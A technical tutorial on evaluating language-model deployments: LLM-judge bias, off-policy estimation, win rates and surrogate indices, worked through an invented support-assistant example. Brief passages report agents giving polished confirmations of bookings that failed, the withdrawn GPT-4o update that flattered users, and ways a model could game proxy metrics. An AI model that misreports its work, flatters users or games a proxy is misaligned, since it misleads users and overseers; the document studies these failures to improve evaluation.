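# Evaluating language models against the outcomes a deployer values: off-policy estimates, judge correction and release decisions

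## The outcome, the score and the two errors in a model comparison

A company that builds a product on a large language model repeatedly has to decide which model to run and how to instruct it. It may be comparing two models from different suppliers, or one model under two prompts, to learn which would produce more of an outcome it values, such as support tickets that stay resolved or code changes that reviewers merge. The most direct method is an A/B test, a randomised experiment that assigns some users to the current version and others to the new one. Such tests are slow. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at Meta in which one readout takes seven days and a typical experiment settles only a handful of the comparisons that teams would like to make. Companies therefore do much of their comparing offline, on stored or freshly generated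 replies, using an easier measurement in place of the outcome they value. Usually a second language model reads and grades each reply, but the model with the better grades can be the one that serves users worse.

### Policies, outcomes and values

A policy is the configuration that turns prompts into responses: the model, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its settings and its tools. Changing any of these makes a new policy, though people often call a policy by the name of its model. The outcome, Y, is what the deployer values, and the deployer observes it only after the response. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) uses the example of a support agent. Y is 1 for a ticket if the agent resolves it without handing off to a human and the customer does not make contact again within seven days, and 0 otherwise.

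A proxy score, S, is a cheap measurement that stands in for the outcome, Y. It usually comes from a judge, a language model that scores or compares responses. To check or correct the judge, a team compares its scores with a reference label, an expensive label that the team treats as the truth. This is often a human rating or a stronger model's score. The reference label need not be the outcome, so a judge that agrees with it may still give scores that don't track Y.

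What the company wants to compare is the value of each policy, and the definition takes a little care. Every ticket has one outcome if model A answers it and another, possibly different, if model B does. The customer gets only one reply, so the company sees only one of the two. Statisticians call them potential outcomes and write them Y(A) and Y(B). The value of a policy π is the average potential outcome over the whole target population:

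V(π) = E[Y(π)]

V(π) is the resolution rate the company would see if policy π answered every ticket. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) set up the choice of a language model in these terms in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. V(π) is similar to, but distinct from, the average outcome on the tickets that the policy happened to answer.

### A support assistant with two candidate models

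Take a support assistant that writes either short or long replies, and two models that could run it. The figures are invented.

| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Share of model A's replies | 80% | 20% |
| Share of model B's replies | 20% | 80% |
| Judge passes the reply | 60% | 80% |
| Ticket is truly resolved | 70% | 60% |

The pass and resolution rates depend only on the length of the reply, whichever model wrote it, and neither model's choice of length depends on the ticket. Within each reply type, verdict and resolution are independent: a long reply that passes resolves the ticket 60% of the time, and so does a long reply that fails. The true values follow by weighting the resolution rates by each model's mix of replies:

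V(A) = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.68

V(B) = 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.62

The same weighting of the judge's pass rates gives:

Judge's average for A = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.64

Judge's average for B = 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.76

So the judge scores B twelve points higher, but B's ticket resolution rate is six points lower. A company that trusted the judge would switch to the worse model.

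Some real judges favour longer answers, as the judge in the example does, but far from all of them do. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, and scored their preference from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer). Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) instead measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found it below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges under a single pairwise rubric. Formatting may matter more. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred text with markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content, and their preference was much stronger than that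 of two human annotators. "Long" in the example can stand for any feature of a reply that raises the score without raising the resolution rate.

### Two errors

Let M(π) be the average score in whatever data the company holds on a policy, and S(π) the score a ticket's reply would get under that policy. The distance between M(π) and the true value then splits into two parts:

M(π) − V(π) = ( M(π) − E[S(π)] ) + ( E[S(π)] − E[Y(π)] )

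The left-hand bracket is the comparability error. It arises when the models have different prompts, users or random draws, so that the average in the data differs from the average over the whole population. The right-hand bracket is the measurement error, which arises when the score differs from the outcome.

Comparability error can reverse the ranking of two models even when no judge is involved. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that the company records true resolutions, that half of all tickets are easy and half hard, and that under either model an easy ticket is ten percentage points more likely than average to be resolved and a hard one ten points less likely. If three quarters of the tickets in A's log are hard, against one quarter in B's, the logged resolution rate is 63% for A and 67% for B. A is the better model but looks worse because it got more of the hard tickets. Frauen and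 colleagues describe the same problem in routing, where a system sends difficult queries to the larger model, which then looks weak in the logs.

Users can cause the same distortion by choosing which model they use. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model with a reputation for it and then rates its summaries more generously. Hand-off rules are a subtler source. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) at the Brazilian bank Nubank point out that a team can typically raise its satisfaction score by passing hard cases and frustrated customers straight to humans. If two agents have different hand-off rules, their satisfaction scores are averaged over different customers, and the agent that hands off customers sooner may well look better.

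Random sampling is a less serious source of error. A model usually gives varying replies to the same prompt, so a small sample from A may by chance contain more long replies than its usual fifth. This error shrinks as replies accumulate, but a routing rule's effect does not, because each new batch of logs comes through the same rule.

In the original example, both models face the same tickets and only measurement error remains. The judge understates A by four points (64% against a true 68%) and overstates B by fourteen (76% against a true 62%). The eighteen-point difference between these errors turns B's six-point deficit into a twelve-point lead. If the judge had overstated both models by fourteen points, its scores would have been wrong, but it would still have ranked A above B.

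More judged examples do not help. With 100 judged tickets for each model, a 95% confidence interval for B's lead would typically run from about −1 to +25 points, and a careful team would hesitate. With 10,000 for each, it would run from about +10.7 to +13.3. The interval has narrowed around +12, the lead measured by the judge, but the true value is −6. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty from seeing few replies, but this error comes from what the judge measures and is the same in every batch. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about a judge biased towards long responses, where no number of scores identifies the effect on users without unbiased reference labels.

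The bias need not be as gross as in the example. Schultzberg works through a judge that passes 90% of good outputs and rejects 95% of bad ones. A revision raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the gain of 2.0 points shrinks to 1.7 and keeps its sign. But let the judge pass only 87% of the good outputs from the new version, and the pass rates become:

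Old version: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 0.5855

New version: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.5830

A three-point difference in how often the judge recognises good work has made a real improvement look like a loss of a quarter of a point. The support judge has a related problem. It applies the same standard to every long reply, whichever model wrote it, but its errors affect the two models unequally because B writes four times as many long replies.

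In a real support system, an agent can score well and still fail at the task. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that authenticate the user, narrate a plan and end with a polished confirmation, even though the booking failed or the record never changed. A judge given only this narration will pass them.

Raw scores can rank models correctly even when they misestimate the models' values. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five policies on 4,961 prompts from the public site Chatbot Arena. In 50 repeated runs, ordinary 95% intervals around the raw judge averages never contained the reference value, yet the averages put 90.9% of the pairs of policies in the right order. One of the five policies was deliberately unhelpful, which presumably made some pairs easy to order. Raw scores are most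 likely to reverse the order of two models when the models are close in value and differ in style, as is the case in many product decisions.

### From judge to reference label to outcome

A team that doubts its judge will normally test it against reference labels, usually human ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes alignment with human judgments as the typical test of a judge's validity. Schultzberg likewise finds that standard validation covers agreement with humans on single outputs and on the ranking of whole models. These tests check whether the judge matches the labels. A high score is evidence of resolved tickets only if the labels also track resolution, which most validation work doesn't test. If the raters who check the support judge share its bias toward long replies, agreement can be perfect and B will still come out twelve points ahead.

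The usual figures overstate even the link between the judge's verdict and the human label. Norman and colleagues report that validation in practice relies on exact-match agreement, the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's κ corrects for. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, a standard set of paired answers with expert verdicts, a judge with 85% exact match had a κ of only about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the exact-match figure also leaves out the pairs that humans called ties.

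A claim that a judge agrees with humans is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that had been rated by both a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers. One judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, so they were not answering at random and seem to have been rating something else. The experts also had a second round in which they could see one another's scores, so the panels differed in procedure as well as membership, and the study does not show which difference mattered.

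*GAUGE* (2026), a study of task-oriented agents in conversation with simulated users, gives the clearest case of judges that predict the human label well when the label does not predict the outcome. Three annotators rated satisfaction in 150 transcripts, and two judges reproduced their ratings with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the annotators matched one another, which is excellent by the usual standard. Yet 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfied had failed the task, against 57.3% of the whole sample, so satisfaction was unrelated to whether the agent had done the job. The sample contained more failures than the ordinary mix of tasks, so the 57.5% does not estimate how often satisfied customers leave without getting what they needed.

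User ratings can also diverge from a model's performance. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues had 162 participants work with a model after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its ability. Whether the model met participants' expectations and how confident they were in working with it predicted how their impressions changed, but the quality of the finished work did not. A language model graded that work, so this comparison also depends on a judge, though the researchers checked its grades against human raters on a subset.

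Methods papers have the same problem because of the labels they choose. The reference value in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment is the average quality score from GPT-5, so their results concern how well a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive judge's scores. That is useful to know, but the experiment includes no user outcome. Li and colleagues point out that a label poorly aligned with the product outcome yields "a precise score for the wrong construct", which later calibration cannot repair.

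A judge's offline scores can track online results. Gupta and colleagues required a minimum level of agreement among human raters before they trusted a judge, then ran A/B tests on five support agents. Because they measured the online results, they could compare them with the offline scores, and they report a strong correlation between the two.

### Two families of methods

Methods for dealing with these errors come from two bodies of work, both of which Frauen and colleagues discuss. Counterfactual and off-policy estimation addresses the comparability error. It uses data from one policy to estimate what another would have achieved on the whole population. Importance weighting, for instance, counts a logged reply more heavily the more likely the new model is to write it. Replaying the same prompts through both models serves the same purpose, as does randomising which model a user gets. All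 of these methods average the scores they are given, so even a flawless one, applied to the support judge's verdicts, returns 64% for A and 76% for B.

Judge correction and validation address the measurement error. They use a small sample with reference labels to estimate how far the judge's scores differ from the labels, then adjust the average scores. The corrected scores estimate only what the labels measure, so a judge corrected to satisfaction ratings estimates satisfaction. Correction alone does not remove the effect of a routing rule that gave one model the hard tickets, and a correction learned on one model's replies may fail on another's.

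Jin and Syrgkanis similarly divide the task into outcome generation, which determines what reply a model would have written in a given case, and outcome scoring, which determines what that reply is worth, separately from who chose to ask for it. They use a simulator that reruns the models on stored prompts for generation, and a small randomised experiment with real outcome labels for scoring.

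## Defining the outcome to be estimated

Before a company can estimate the value of a policy, V(π) = E[Y(π)], it has to decide what counts as one observation, how long after the reply to measure the outcome, which customers the average covers, and whether an average is the right summary. It should write these choices down before it sees the data, because a team that chooses afterwards may well find a definition under which its favourite model wins.

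### Units, customers and hand-offs

A judge can score a single reply, but resolving a ticket often takes a whole conversation, and customers may decide whether to stay with a company only after several conversations. The choice of unit (reply, ticket or customer) can change which model looks better. In a hypothetical group of 100 customers, 90 open one ticket each and ten open ten each. Model C resolves 80% of the occasional customers' tickets and 40% of the frequent customers' tickets. Model D resolves 70% and 60%. D resolves more tickets overall, 123 of 190 against C's 112, but C has the higher average resolution rate per customer, 76% against 69%. The ticket count suits a company concerned about support costs, and the customer average suits one concerned about losing subscribers.

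Treating a repeat message about the same problem as part of the original ticket is safer than opening a new one. If each repeat message opens a new ticket, a model's failures add tickets to its own denominator, and the two models are no longer evaluated on the same population.

The people in a test may also differ from the people the company will serve. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) drew on the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. They warn that short experiments can include too many very active users and miss anyone who does not visit during the test. A one-week test of C and D would include most of the frequent customers but few of the occasional ones, so it would favour D even if the company averaged by customer.

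Hand-offs to human staff raise a similar problem. When an agent raises its satisfaction score by passing on hard cases, its self-service rate, the share of support needs that customers settle without a human agent, usually falls. Gupta and colleagues track both measures at Nubank. Suppose an assistant satisfies 80% of customers on 70 easy tickets and 40% on 30 hard ones, or 68% overall. If it passes every hard ticket to a person, its own satisfaction score rises to 80%, though its replies are no better and it handles 70 tickets instead of 100. A better agent can improve both measures. Nubank's card-delivery agent gained 37 points in satisfaction and 29 in self-service over earlier variants, partly because it had new abilities such as reissuing a card, which had previously required a person.

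The support example avoids the trade-off by averaging over all tickets and scoring a hand-off as 0. But a failed attempt also scores 0, so an agent that keeps a customer it cannot help scores no lower than one that hands the customer off. The company should therefore also measure satisfaction across all tickets, whoever finishes them.

### Average value and win rate

To choose between two models, a company needs only the difference in their values, V(B) − V(A). It needs the level, V(B), to decide whether the better model is good enough to deploy or worth its price. If it can send different tickets to different models, it needs the value in each context x, V(π | x) = E[Y(π) | X = x]. If C answered the occasional customers and D the frequent ones, the company would resolve 69% of tickets, and the average resolution rate across customers would be 78%. Both figures are higher than either model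 achieves alone. Estimates for separate contexts are less precise because each uses fewer tickets.

Much of the evaluation of language models uses a win rate instead, the probability that one model's reply to a prompt is better than the other's. If Q is the quality of a reply and ties count as half, B's win rate against A is:

W(B, A) = P(Q(B) > Q(A)) + ½ P(Q(B) = Q(A))

A win rate ignores the size of each win, so it can favour the model with the lower average. Suppose the company measures how many minutes of staff time each reply saves:

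| | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved on 70% of tickets | 10 | 12 |
| Minutes saved on the other 30% | 10 | 0 |
| Average minutes saved | 10 | 8.4 |
| Win rate | 30% | 70% |

The uneven model wins most comparisons but saves less time. This conflict cannot arise when the outcome is either 0 or 1, because every win is then the same size. In that case W(B, A) = ½ + ½[V(B) − V(A)], which gives B a win rate of 47% in the support example. Sriraman and Block (2026) note the same equivalence in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

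One argument for the win rate, made by Sood (2026) in *From Scores to Signs*, is that a judge can often pick the better of two replies even when it can't place either on a stable scale. Sood also argues that a win rate keeps its meaning if the scale drifts. The evidence comes from 480 labelled replies in the public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's data. The cheap judge gave 61% of them the same score, 0.85, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with the reference labels. When it scored two replies differently, though, it put them in the right order 73.6% of the time.

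Most of those pairs compare answers to different prompts. Sood also found 49 pairs of replies to the same prompt. The judge tied on 23 of them and was right on 22 of the other 26. It was right on all 18 pairs that involved a deliberately unhelpful policy, but on only four of the remaining eight. Eight pairs are too few to show much about how well the judge separates two competent models.

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that only a win rate, or a win rate computed from rescaled preference probabilities, meets two requirements for an evaluation based solely on preferences between pairs of replies. If each model has a single possible reply, the evaluation must rise with the probability that raters prefer that reply. If prompts and replies vary, it must weight each case by how often it occurs.

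An average reward qualifies only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which each reply y has a numerical reward r(y) and

P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

That assumption is demanding. If raters prefer reply A to reply B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real preferences need not follow this pattern. Sriraman and Block go further and doubt that a numerical reward nobody ever observes means anything beyond an ordering.

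The theorem applies to a company that has only preferences. Resolved tickets, minutes and money have their own units, so a company that records them has no reason to discard the magnitudes. Sood accepts that safety thresholds, business targets and cost-benefit calculations need more than a win rate.

A win rate also depends on how the analyst forms the pairs. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of customer. The old model saves them 2, 4 and 6 minutes respectively, and the new model saves them 3, 5 and 1. When the analyst compares the models on the same kind of customer, the new model does better for two kinds out of three, a win rate of 67%. But if the analyst compares a random customer of the new model with a random customer of the old one, the new model wins three of the nine possible pairings, or 33%.

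Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, analyse this reversal in medical trials. A trial can measure how often a treated patient does better than a different, untreated one, but not how often the same patient would do better with the treatment than without it, because no patient experiences both. They propose comparing patients who share the same recorded characteristics, which comes closer to a within-patient comparison. In a trial with over 12,000 brain-injury patients, their measure gave a statistically significant result where the traditional pairing did not.

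For language models, the problem arises when comparing offline and online tests. Offline, both models can answer the same prompt, but in an A/B test different customers use each model. A win rate could therefore be 67% offline and 33% online, with both figures correct. The difference in average value doesn't depend on how customers are paired because, as *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) explains, the average of the individual differences equals the difference of the averages. In the example, it is −1 minute under either pairing. This is a good reason for a company to prefer the difference in averages if it can measure its outcome in real units.

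### Early signals and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Online data come from real users, but a thumbs-up or a return visit is still a proxy if the company values something else. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

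OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Its offline evaluations "generally looked good", though none of those it used for deployment tracked sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

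Training for the update also used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. OpenAI's A/B tests also include thumbs data, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so the test probably shared a bias with the training and was a poor independent check on it.

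According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users in the test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The article also reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy before the release. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, so it is unclear how plainly the testers named the problem.

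In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Using a longer-term measure might not have been enough. If people come back because a model flatters them, return visits will favour the flattering model for as long as the effect lasts. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) names a different outcome, whether users leave having done what they came for, although the company still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

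The support example's seven-day rule has a milder form of the same problem. It counts a case as resolved even if the customer gives up and never writes again, so a model could raise its score by discouraging people from writing back.

On the platforms that Sigerson and colleagues surveyed, most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find one experiment in which a significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including changes to the quality of content. Facebook switched off the ranking terms that demoted clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but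 by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

A change in how a chatbot flatters or informs its users seems more like these cases than like a new button, which is a reason for caution. There is also little evidence for the general reassurance, because few companies run long experiments and they tend to stop the obviously bad ones early.

### Outcomes that take months

Some outcomes arrive too late to measure in a practical test, such as whether the support company's customers renew their subscriptions after six months. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine a short experiment with historical records to deal with this. The experiment includes which model each customer had and some early signals, Z, but not the late outcome, L. The records include early signals and late outcomes for other customers, but need not identify which model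 served them. Both contain background characteristics, X.

The company first uses the records to predict the late outcome from the early signals. This prediction is the surrogate index:

μ(z, x) = E[L | Z = z, X = x]

It then computes the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the averages:

Estimated effect of B = E[μ(Z, X) | B] − E[μ(Z, X) | A]

Suppose the early signal is whether the ticket stayed resolved for seven days, and that in the past 90% of customers whose ticket stayed resolved renewed, compared with 80% of the others. The index then averages 0.68 × 0.90 + 0.32 × 0.80 = 86.8% under A and 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.80 = 86.2% under B. The company would predict that the renewal rate is 0.6 percentage points lower under B than under A.

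The prediction is right only if three assumptions hold. Assignment to A or B must be random, or as good as random given X, which an A/B test ensures. Surrogacy requires that, among customers with the same early signals and background, knowing which model a customer had does not help predict renewal. Comparability requires that the same signals and background predict renewal in the same way in the old records and in the experiment. The company cannot test the assumptions with only these two datasets.

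Surrogacy fails if a model affects renewal by a route that the signals miss. Suppose B's longer replies make customers feel looked after, which adds one point to renewals whether or not the ticket stays resolved. B's true effect is then +0.4 points, and the index has the wrong sign. Athey and colleagues derive a limit on this error. If the direct effect is never larger than c, and the company assigns a share p of customers to B, the index is off by at most

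c × E[ρ(Z, X)(1 − ρ(Z, X))] / [p(1 − p)]

where ρ(Z, X) is the probability that a customer with those signals and background had B. The multiplier is small when the signals nearly reveal which model the customer had. Seven-day resolution reveals almost nothing about that, so with an even split the multiplier is 0.996, and a direct effect of little more than 0.6 points could reverse the conclusion.

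Surrogacy also fails if an unrecorded trait influences both the signals and the outcome. For example, customers with simple accounts may get their tickets resolved easily and renew anyway. If resolving a ticket raises renewal by only four points, and these customers account for the other six points of the ten-point gap, B's true effect is −0.24 points rather than −0.6. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this problem can cause overestimates, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops another approach to it.

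Adding more early signals can help predict a later outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. The prediction works for informative advertisements but fails for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Time spent on the seller's site would partly distinguish the two.

The index was tested on a job-training programme in California that had followed its participants for nine years. One site, Riverside, served as the experiment, and three others served as the historical records. The programme raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. An index built from the first six quarters of data, a year and a half, came close with an estimate of 6.1 points. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, which overstated the long-term effect because the benefit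 faded. With only one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, tried a simpler version at Netflix. They predicted each member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the same outcome on each of the first 14:

Predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

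Here Yₜ is the outcome on day t, and the β coefficients come from earlier data on the same members or from a similar test. Across 1,098 test arms, the two-week index and the full two-month measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure is less striking given that labeling every arm "not significant" would have matched about 79% of the two-month results.

The launch decisions are more informative. Of the arms that the index would have launched, 79% had a significant positive effect at two months. The index would have launched 65% of all the arms with such an effect, and none with a significant negative effect. A company using the index would need about 50% more experiments to find the same number of improvements, but a two-week cycle would let it run up to four times as many. On these figures, the faster cycle is probably worth it for Netflix.

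The Netflix result does not transfer easily to a support assistant. The first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, which guarantees some agreement between them, whereas seven-day resolution is not part of a renewal six months later. The tests also all concerned personalisation algorithms, and Sigerson and colleagues report that an index tends to work only for experiments like those that produced it. They add that a permanent change breaks the surrogacy assumption, because it keeps affecting users after the early signals have been measured. A new support model is such a change, because it will answer the same customer again next month. Surrogacy within one experiment also does not establish trial-level surrogacy, the extent to which effects on a proxy predict effects on the outcome across many revisions.

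The workshop's participants agreed that a company must run at least some long experiments to validate an index. For the support assistant, seven-day resolution is easier to defend as the main outcome, and the company can check renewal later in a group of customers who stay on the old model.

### A specification for the support assistant

Suppose the company now runs model A and is considering B. Its specification could read as follows:

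| Choice | Specification |
|---|---|
| Policies | A and B, each with a fixed system prompt, settings, tools and hand-off rule |
| Unit | One ticket, including any further messages about the same problem within seven days |
| Assignment in a test | By customer, so that nobody switches between models |
| Target population | All tickets that reach the assistant in the coming quarter, including those it hands to a person |
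| Outcome, Y | 1 if the assistant resolves the ticket without a hand-off and the customer does not make contact about it again within seven days; otherwise 0 |
| Main quantity | V(B) − V(A), in percentage points, with every ticket weighted equally |
| Breakdown | The same difference for easy and hard tickets, and for occasional and frequent customers |
| Other measures | Hand-off rate; satisfaction across all tickets, whoever finishes them; a follow-up survey of customers who did not write back |
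| Later check | Renewal after six months, compared with a randomly chosen group that stays on A |
| True answer in the invented example | 62% − 68% = −6 points |

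## Estimating a new model's value from an old model's logs

The support company already runs model A, so it has thousands of tickets that A answered, with the outcome of each. It has no outcomes for model B. Off-policy evaluation estimates B's value from A's tickets. A is called the logging policy and B the candidate. The method works because A sometimes writes the reply that B would have written, and the outcomes of those replies are evidence about B. The company has to weight each outcome by how often B would write that reply relative to how often A does.

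### Inverse propensity scoring

Let x be a ticket and t the text of a reply. The logging policy writes t in answer to x with probability π₀(t | x), and the candidate does so with probability π(t | x). Let m(x, t) be the average outcome when ticket x receives reply t. The candidate's value is

V(π) = E[ Σₜ π(t | x) m(x, t) ]

where the sum covers every possible reply and the expectation covers the tickets. Multiplying and dividing each term by π₀(t | x) leaves the value unchanged:

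V(π) = E[ Σₜ π₀(t | x) × (π(t | x) / π₀(t | x)) × m(x, t) ]

The sum now runs over replies in the logging policy's proportions, which are the proportions in the log. The ratio in the middle is the importance weight, w. The candidate's value is therefore the average of wY over the logging policy's replies, and the company can estimate it from n logged tickets:

V̂(IPS) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ

This is inverse propensity scoring, or IPS. The "propensity" is the logging probability π₀, which the weight has in its denominator.

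In the support example only the length of a reply matters, so each length can count as a single reply. A writes short replies 80% of the time and B 20%, which gives a short reply a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A long reply gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. A typical log of 1,000 tickets looks like this:

| | Tickets | Resolved | Passed by the judge | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 800 | 560 | 480 | 0.25 |
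| Long reply | 200 | 120 | 160 | 4 |

Weighted resolution rate = (0.25 × 560 + 4 × 120) / 1,000 = 62%

That is B's true value, and the company has obtained it without showing B to a single customer.

The derivation requires the logging policy to have some chance of writing every reply the candidate might write, or the division fails. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) uses this requirement as its standard condition for an unbiased estimate. The probabilities must also be correct, and the logged tickets must represent the target population. If a routing rule kept hard tickets out of A's log, reweighting the remaining tickets cannot correct for their absence.

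The log must also record anything that influences both the reply and the outcome. Suppose staff switch A to longer replies whenever a customer sounds angry, but don't record the anger. The logged long replies then went to unusually difficult customers, and IPS will count the effect of their anger as an effect of reply length.

Dudík and colleagues also assume that each case is independent of earlier actions, but in a conversation, a customer's second message depends on the first reply. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates each turn separately, given the conversation so far, and does not claim to estimate the value of the whole conversation without bias. A company that measures one outcome per ticket would have to weight each conversation by the product of the ratios for all its replies.

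### Correct weights leave the judge's error in place

If the company feeds the judge's verdicts into the same formula, it gets

Weighted pass rate = (0.25 × 480 + 4 × 160) / 1,000 = 76%

This is the judge's average for B, not B's resolution rate, even though the weights are perfect and there is no routing, confounding or missing coverage.

The result is general, because the derivation never uses the fact that Y is an outcome. Let M be any quantity recorded for each logged reply, and M(π) its value for a ticket under policy π. Then

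E[wM under the logging policy] = E[ Σₜ π₀(t | x) × (π(t | x) / π₀(t | x)) × E(M | x, t) ] = E[M(π)]

The weighted average over the log converges to E[M(π)] as the number of tickets grows, by the law of large numbers. When M is the judge's score, weighting removes the comparability error but leaves all of the measurement error.

Removing one error can increase the total error. The unweighted pass rate in A's log is 64%, close to B's true value of 62% only because two errors nearly cancel. Correct weighting removes one of them, which moves the estimate to 76%.

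If the company used human ratings instead of the judge's score, it would estimate B's average human rating. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) defines its target as the average score a trusted rater would give the new model's replies. The other estimators below also estimate the average of whatever label the company uses.

### Self-normalisation

IPS is sensitive to chance variation in the mix of replies. Suppose the log contains 220 long replies instead of 200, with the same resolution rates. The weighted average rises to 66.5% because each of the 20 additional long replies counts four times, and the weights now add up to 1,075 for 1,000 tickets.

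Self-normalised IPS, or SNIPS, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tickets:

V̂(SNIPS) = Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

SNIPS gives an estimated resolution rate of 61.8% on the log with 220 long replies. Over repeated logs of 1,000 tickets, its standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for IPS. Unlike IPS, SNIPS also cannot return a resolution rate above 100%.

The price is a small bias, because the ratio of two unbiased averages is not itself unbiased. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, so it matters mainly in small logs. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare SNIPS with an alternative that subtracts a constant β from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

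V̂(β) = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(Yᵢ − β)

They prove that in large samples SNIPS behaves like this estimator with β set to the candidate's true value, V(π). The variance is lowest when β is Cov(w, wY) / Var(w), which usually differs from V(π), so using this β does at least as well as SNIPS in large samples. For the support assistant, the best β is 0.593 and V(π) is 0.62, and using the best β would cut the variance by only 0.2%. Jeunen and Gupta expect larger gains when the two policies differ a lot, but still regard SNIPS as a convenient default for very small logs.

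Self-normalisation can hide a failure of coverage. Suppose A wrote only short replies. Every ticket would have a weight of 0.2, and IPS would return 14%, which is obviously too low. SNIPS would return 70%, which looks plausible but is only the resolution rate for short replies and leaves out the long replies that make up most of B's output. The failure shows in the average weight, which is 0.2 when it should be close to 1. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes this problem in recommender systems, where SNIPS stays biased even with unlimited data if the weights don't average 1.

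### Effective sample size

Weighting costs precision. B's estimate depends mostly on the 200 long replies in A's log, and the 800 short ones contribute little. The usual summary is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For the support log,

n_eff = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 3,250 ≈ 308

So 1,000 of A's tickets are worth about 308 of B's, or 31%. If half of A's replies had been long, the weights would be 0.4 and 1.6 and the figure would be 74%. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that the choice of logging policy can greatly change the same estimator's accuracy. A company that expects to test new models therefore has a reason to vary its current model's replies in advance.

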